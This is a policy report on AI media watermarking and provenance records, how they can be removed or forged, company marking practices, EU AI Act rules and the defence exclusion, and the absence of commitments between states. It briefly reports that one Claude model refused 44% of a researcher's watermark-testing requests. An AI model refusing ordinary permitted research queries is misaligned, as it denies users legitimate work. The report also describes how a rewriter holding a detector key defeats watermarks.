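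*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026), a study from a university in St Petersburg, tested Claude for a watermark without the key or access to Anthropic's detector. A rival government might be in a similar position. Ten versions of the test found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

A redesigned test found a strong pattern in Fable and none in two other Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals clustered around certain digits. This broke a condition Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the formal result was inconclusive. By November Anthropic had marked the other two models as well. One then showed Fable's pattern, while the other still showed none. An open model without a watermark had also produced a pattern as strong as Fable's. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible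 explanation for Fable's pattern but writes that only the provider's detector can determine whether Fable's text is marked.

The audited company openly says it uses watermarks and describes the method. A government that wanted to catch another state's unmarked generator would have a harder task unless that state gave it a detector or a key. But a rival that received a key to check compliance could also use it to remove marks from its own forgeries. In the *OpenMarkX* tests, detection fell to 0% for one watermark and 3% for the other when the rewriter had the private detector or key. A detector run by a third party, with a limit on queries, would expose less, but both governments would have to trust whoever ran it.

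Even a perfect detector would miss content that a state made with its own generator or with an open model, whose code and weights anyone can download and change. Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open models to carry no marks. Text from commercial models can also lack a reliable mark. Anthropic lists six older Claude models whose text may not reliably carry the watermark under some settings.

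An AI watermark in an official video shows only that the video has probably passed through a particular company's generator. A government that had promised not to publish generated footage could say it had used the generator only to sharpen real footage, and analysts would need the original to test that claim.

### Combining watermarks with signed records

Many of these weaknesses come from using a watermark alone. Young and colleagues examined a company using three methods together: a signed C2PA record, a watermark that leads back to a stored copy of that record, and a fingerprint of the content. They listed 60 possible combinations of results and found that 20 give high confidence that the file matches what the company signed.

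In all 20, either the file still has its valid record, or the watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches the file. A watermark without a matching hash never gives high confidence. The pairing therefore helps most when a platform has stripped the record but left the picture unchanged. A recompressed copy gives a weaker result, which the Microsoft team would show only to forensic investigators, who could include government analysts.

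The figure of 20 out of 60 is not a success rate, because some combinations are much more common than others. It also holds only if the company generated and signed the media on secure servers. Young and colleagues expect advanced attackers, such as those working for states, to be able to defeat all three methods even in their best current forms. Rival governments are the users most likely to face such attackers.

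Combining the methods can also expose contradictions. *Authenticated Contradictions* tested 3,500 images, made up of seven versions each of 500 AI-generated pictures. In 2,000 of them, a valid C2PA record described only human editing while a watermark identified the picture as AI-generated, and each check succeeded on its own. A public checking tool that read only the record described the same picture as AI-generated or human-edited, depending on which record the researchers had attached. A check that compared the record with the watermark sorted all 3,500 images correctly.

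The perfect score came from a controlled test of one robust watermark, which nobody was trying to remove. If an attacker removed it, only the misleading record would remain, and the joint check would find no contradiction. The researchers also knew that every picture was AI-generated, which analysts in a border clash would not know. Putting a forged AI mark on a genuine photograph and then signing it under a new name would produce the same contradiction as passing off an AI picture as real. To tell the two apart, the rival would need the original file or another source, such as its own satellite images of the river.

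## What have companies and governments committed to since 2023, and does any of it bind states towards one another?

Since 2023, companies have made most of the promises to mark media, either to the public or to a regulator. Governments have written rules for those companies and, less often, for themselves.

| Date | Commitment | Who it binds | What they must mark | Voluntary? | Does it cover a government's own media? |
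|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments | Seven American AI companies, later fifteen | AI-generated sound and pictures | Yes | No |
| 30 October 2023, revoked 20 January 2025 | US Executive Order 14110 | Federal agencies | Official digital content, under guidance still to be written | No | Yes |
| 21 March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on AI | Nobody | Nothing; it encourages watermarking and labelling | Yes | No |
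| 1 September 2025 | China's labelling measures | Online services, platforms and their users | AI-generated text, images, sound and video | No | Only what officials post as ordinary users |
| 10 June 2026 | EU Code of Practice | Organisations that sign it | The content covered by Article 50 | Yes | Only for public bodies that sign |
| 2 August 2026 (2 December for older systems) | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative AI systems | AI-generated text, images, sound and video | No | Only through the tools officials use, with a defence exclusion |
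| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organisations that use such systems | Deepfakes and some published text | No | Yes, with a defence exclusion |

Eleven days before OpenAI published the workshop proceedings, seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the White House that they would develop provenance records, watermarks or both for their future public systems, along with tools for checking them. The promise did not cover text. The record or watermark was to identify the service or model but did not have to include information about the user.

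President Biden's executive order came closer to the workshop's idea of a state marking its own output. It required the Office of Management and Budget, which issues instructions to federal agencies, to write guidance on labelling and authenticating the content they publish, in consultation with the secretaries of state and defence and the director of national intelligence. The guidance depended on earlier work by the Commerce Department, so it was not due until about the middle of 2025. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The United States could drop the measure without consulting anybody because it had adopted it unilaterally.

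China's measures require a label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata that names the company providing the service. Platforms must check uploads for the metadata label, and users must declare generated content when they post it. The accompanying national standard uses its own metadata format instead of C2PA's and makes cryptographic protection of the label optional, so a foreign analyst could not treat the company's name in a Chinese label as proof of origin. The rules also cover only services offered to the public, so they would not apply to a generator that a ministry built for its own use.

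### How company practice changed

OpenAI began adding C2PA records to images from its DALL·E 3 generator in 2024, and later to those from its other image tools and to Sora's videos. Because these records are easy to lose, it also added Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark to its images on 19 May 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) also introduced a web page where anyone can check an image for the C2PA record and the watermark. OpenAI extended the watermark and the checker to audio on 31 July. On 5 October it announced an expansion to text, but only in the European Union, "to comply with the EU AI Act".

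At launch, the checker recognised only OpenAI's own images, so a government holding a picture of unknown origin would have had to try one company's tool after another. OpenAI said it aimed to support checks across platforms.

Anthropic applies its text watermark outside Europe as well as within it. It began with models launched on or after 2 August 2026 and has since extended the watermark to older ones. Anthropic said it was complying with the AI Act and had no durable way to restrict the watermark to one region. As a result, a European rule affects official writing elsewhere. For example, a press officer in Nairobi who drafts a statement with Claude publishes watermarked text, whether or not her government has chosen to use watermarks.

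Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications teams could put an AI signature on human-written press releases by having Claude clean up, translate or format them. The risk is small for light proofreading, since Anthropic says a handful of corrections may leave too little watermark to detect. It is much greater for translations, which foreign analysts often use to read a ministry's statements.

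The French developer Mistral announced its marking of AI-generated content on 2 December 2026. According to Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, watermarks and C2PA records are always on in its app, Vibe, except for text recognition and speech transcription. They are off by default for developers who build on its models, because some may prefer their own marking system. Organisations that run the models on their own servers must set the watermark's secret values themselves and sign files with their own certificates.

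Under that last arrangement, Mistral supplies the means of marking text, but a defence ministry decides whether another government gains anything from it. The ministry could mark all its generated text and share the key with a rival, keep the key to itself so that nobody outside could check, or skip the set-up and publish unmarked text.

### How far EU law drove the change

The timing strongly suggests that EU law is the reason for marks in text. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to make generated text, images, sound and video detectable by machine, with methods as effective, interoperable and robust as is technically feasible. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December. Anthropic's first watermarked models came just after the first deadline, and Mistral's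 announcement came on the day of the second deadline. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The EU's AI Act explains less about why companies mark pictures and sound than why they mark text. OpenAI's first C2PA records predate the Act's entry into force in August 2024, and the White House commitments are older still. California's law, which also set a deadline, covers images, video and audio but not text. Both Anthropic and OpenAI name the AI Act as their reason for marking text, although another law firm, Barnes & Thornburg, describes Anthropic's watermark as a response to new rules in both Europe and California.

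The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that signatories must mark content in several layers, one of which is digitally signed metadata. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act, and the European Commission warns that they must show their compliance by other means. Google announced on 24 July that it would sign, in a post that the trade publication PPC Land described as openly critical of the rules in places.

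By 18 November the European Commission had listed 266 signatories, 103 of them in the section for providers. Those 103 include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba or the company behind Grok. The Act still applies to those three if they serve the European market. Any regulator would still find it hard to reach a forger who runs an open model on his own computer.

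### The exclusion for defence and national security

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act where they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The reasons given in Recital 24 are that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law governs military matters. How the exclusion affects the workshop's cases depends on who made the generator and who is using it.

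Suppose the defence ministry in the border clash belongs to an EU member state. If it builds a generator solely for deceiving enemy forces, the Act does not apply to that generator. If one of its officers uses a commercial product instead, the provider must still mark the output, because it also sells the product for civilian purposes. Under the recital, however, the officer's own use for defence remains outside the Act, so he has no duty under it to disclose the fake and can try to remove the mark.

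Civilian ministries have less freedom. Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though some uses in criminal investigations are exempt and art and satire have a lighter duty. The European Commission says the duty also applies to public authorities and agencies. A foreign ministry that generated a video of its minister because he was in hospital would therefore have to disclose that the video was artificial, unless it could argue that the video served national security. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* finds the line between national and public security hard to draw in practice, and a government in a crisis would have good reason to interpret national security broadly.

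The disclosure duty is weaker still for text. It covers only generated text published to inform people on matters of public interest, and Barnes & Thornburg note that it does not apply when a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone holds legal responsibility for publishing it. Almost any official statement would qualify for this exemption. The text might still carry the provider's watermark, but the ministry publishing it would not have to disclose that it was generated.

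The exclusion therefore exempts the case that most worried the workshop's participants, a state secretly making a fake to mislead another. Commercial tools still mark their output, which may expose an amateur or a careless official. But a state that wants to deny its part in a fake has a motive to avoid these marks and legal room to do so, and governments outside the EU have even more room.

### Governments that mark their own media

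In January 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts published joint guidance on signed provenance records. The NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025) recommends adopting them across the information ecosystem, including in American national security systems and the companies that supply the armed forces. It also repeats earlier advice that organisations consider authenticating media of high-level officials in particular. The agencies argue that consistently signing one's media makes it harder for a forger to pass off an unsigned fake as genuine. The workshop's suggestion that a state could start alone rests on the same reasoning.

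The agencies prefer "durable credentials", which combine the signed record with a watermark and a fingerprint. They add that checking software can work offline from stored copies of certificates. This partly answers Horvitz's worry about an attacker who cuts communications while a fake is misleading people, provided that analysts already have the file and the right certificates. But a stored copy cannot show whether the issuer has since revoked the certificate.

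The guidance, like Kaye and Dixon, raises the concern that people may distrust media merely because it lacks a record, especially once signing is common. The more consistently a government follows the advice and signs its media, the more suspicion will fall on any genuine video it releases in a hurry without a signature.

None of this obliges the four governments to sign anything. The guidance describes itself as introductory and omits the technical details of secure implementation. *NSA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Content Credentials* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the NSA later removed its press release about the guidance. The four states are also close intelligence partners and have other ways to ask one another whether a video is real.

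Public bodies have made only modest use of these measures. Arizona's Secretary of State, who ran the pilot mentioned earlier, administers elections and has no part in foreign policy. The public bodies that have signed the part of the EU Code for users of AI include the European Court of Auditors, the National Bank of Romania and the councils of Barcelona province and Harghita county, but no foreign or defence ministry. The Code also commits these bodies to label AI-generated content, whereas a government trying to calm a rival mainly needs to authenticate genuine content.

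In the Zelenskyy and Pentagon episodes, officials relied on quick denials. A signature could have shown that those denials were genuine, but the outcome didn't depend on a signature in either episode.

### Standards and agreements between states

Rival governments could check one another's marks more easily if they shared a standard that neither side controlled. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency whose members include China, Russia and the United States, is working towards one with the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. Their joint group includes standards developers, companies, policymakers, researchers and civil society. *Building trust in AI-generated media*, by the group's chair, Sala, describes two recent reports, one comparing how regions regulate generated media and one updating a paper on technical standards.

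This work could eventually make governments less dependent on C2PA's industry coalition. In January 2025 the NSA and its partners expected C2PA's format to become an ISO standard soon, but it still wasn't one when Golaszewski and colleagues wrote in 2026. Even if ISO adopts the format, governments will have to decide separately which issuers to trust, and adoption will not commit any state to using it.

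In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution on AI that encourages tools that help people establish where content came from, such as watermarking and labelling. The United States proposed it, and its rival China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. The resolution is not binding and covers only AI "in the non-military domain". It contains no promise by one government to another about the media it will release in a crisis.

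*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective* (Puscas, 2024), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, sets out ten possible measures. Puscas discussed them in May 2024 with delegates from every UN regional group. The measures include national AI strategies, talks between armed forces, legal reviews of weapons that use AI, a code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and shared practices for testing. Neither provenance nor watermarking is on the list.

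The delegates scored each measure from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for likely impact. Where a measure had two versions, they scored both.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly commit to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Regular talks between armed forces on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agreed principles or limits for particular uses of AI | 3.2 | 3.6 |
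| A new international mechanism for exchanges on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| A UN group of governmental experts on AI confidence-building | 2.5 | 2.7 |

UNIDIR did not ask about marking, so these scores do not show that states reject it. Puscas also cautions that they represent only the states that took part. They do suggest what kind of proposal might be welcome, since the delegates rated a step that a state takes by itself as most acceptable and a new UN body as least. A foreign ministry's promise to sign its own statements would be similar to the step taken alone, both in cost and in the freedom it leaves the state. A promise not to publish generated footage of military events would be closer to the limits on particular uses, which the delegates thought more effective but harder to accept.

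Delegates at the same meeting recalled that confidence-building measures have commonly been agreements between adversaries. In Helsinki in 1975, for example, states promised to notify one another of military exercises. The commitments on marking content do not bind states towards one another in this way. The EU can fine a provider that leaves out a watermark, and China can punish a platform that ignores its labelling rules, but neither law gives a foreign government the right to receive a signed video, a detector or an answer about who made a fake. None of these texts contains a comparable promise between states about signing a ministry's media, and a rival that doubts the signed media has no agreed procedure for asking about it.
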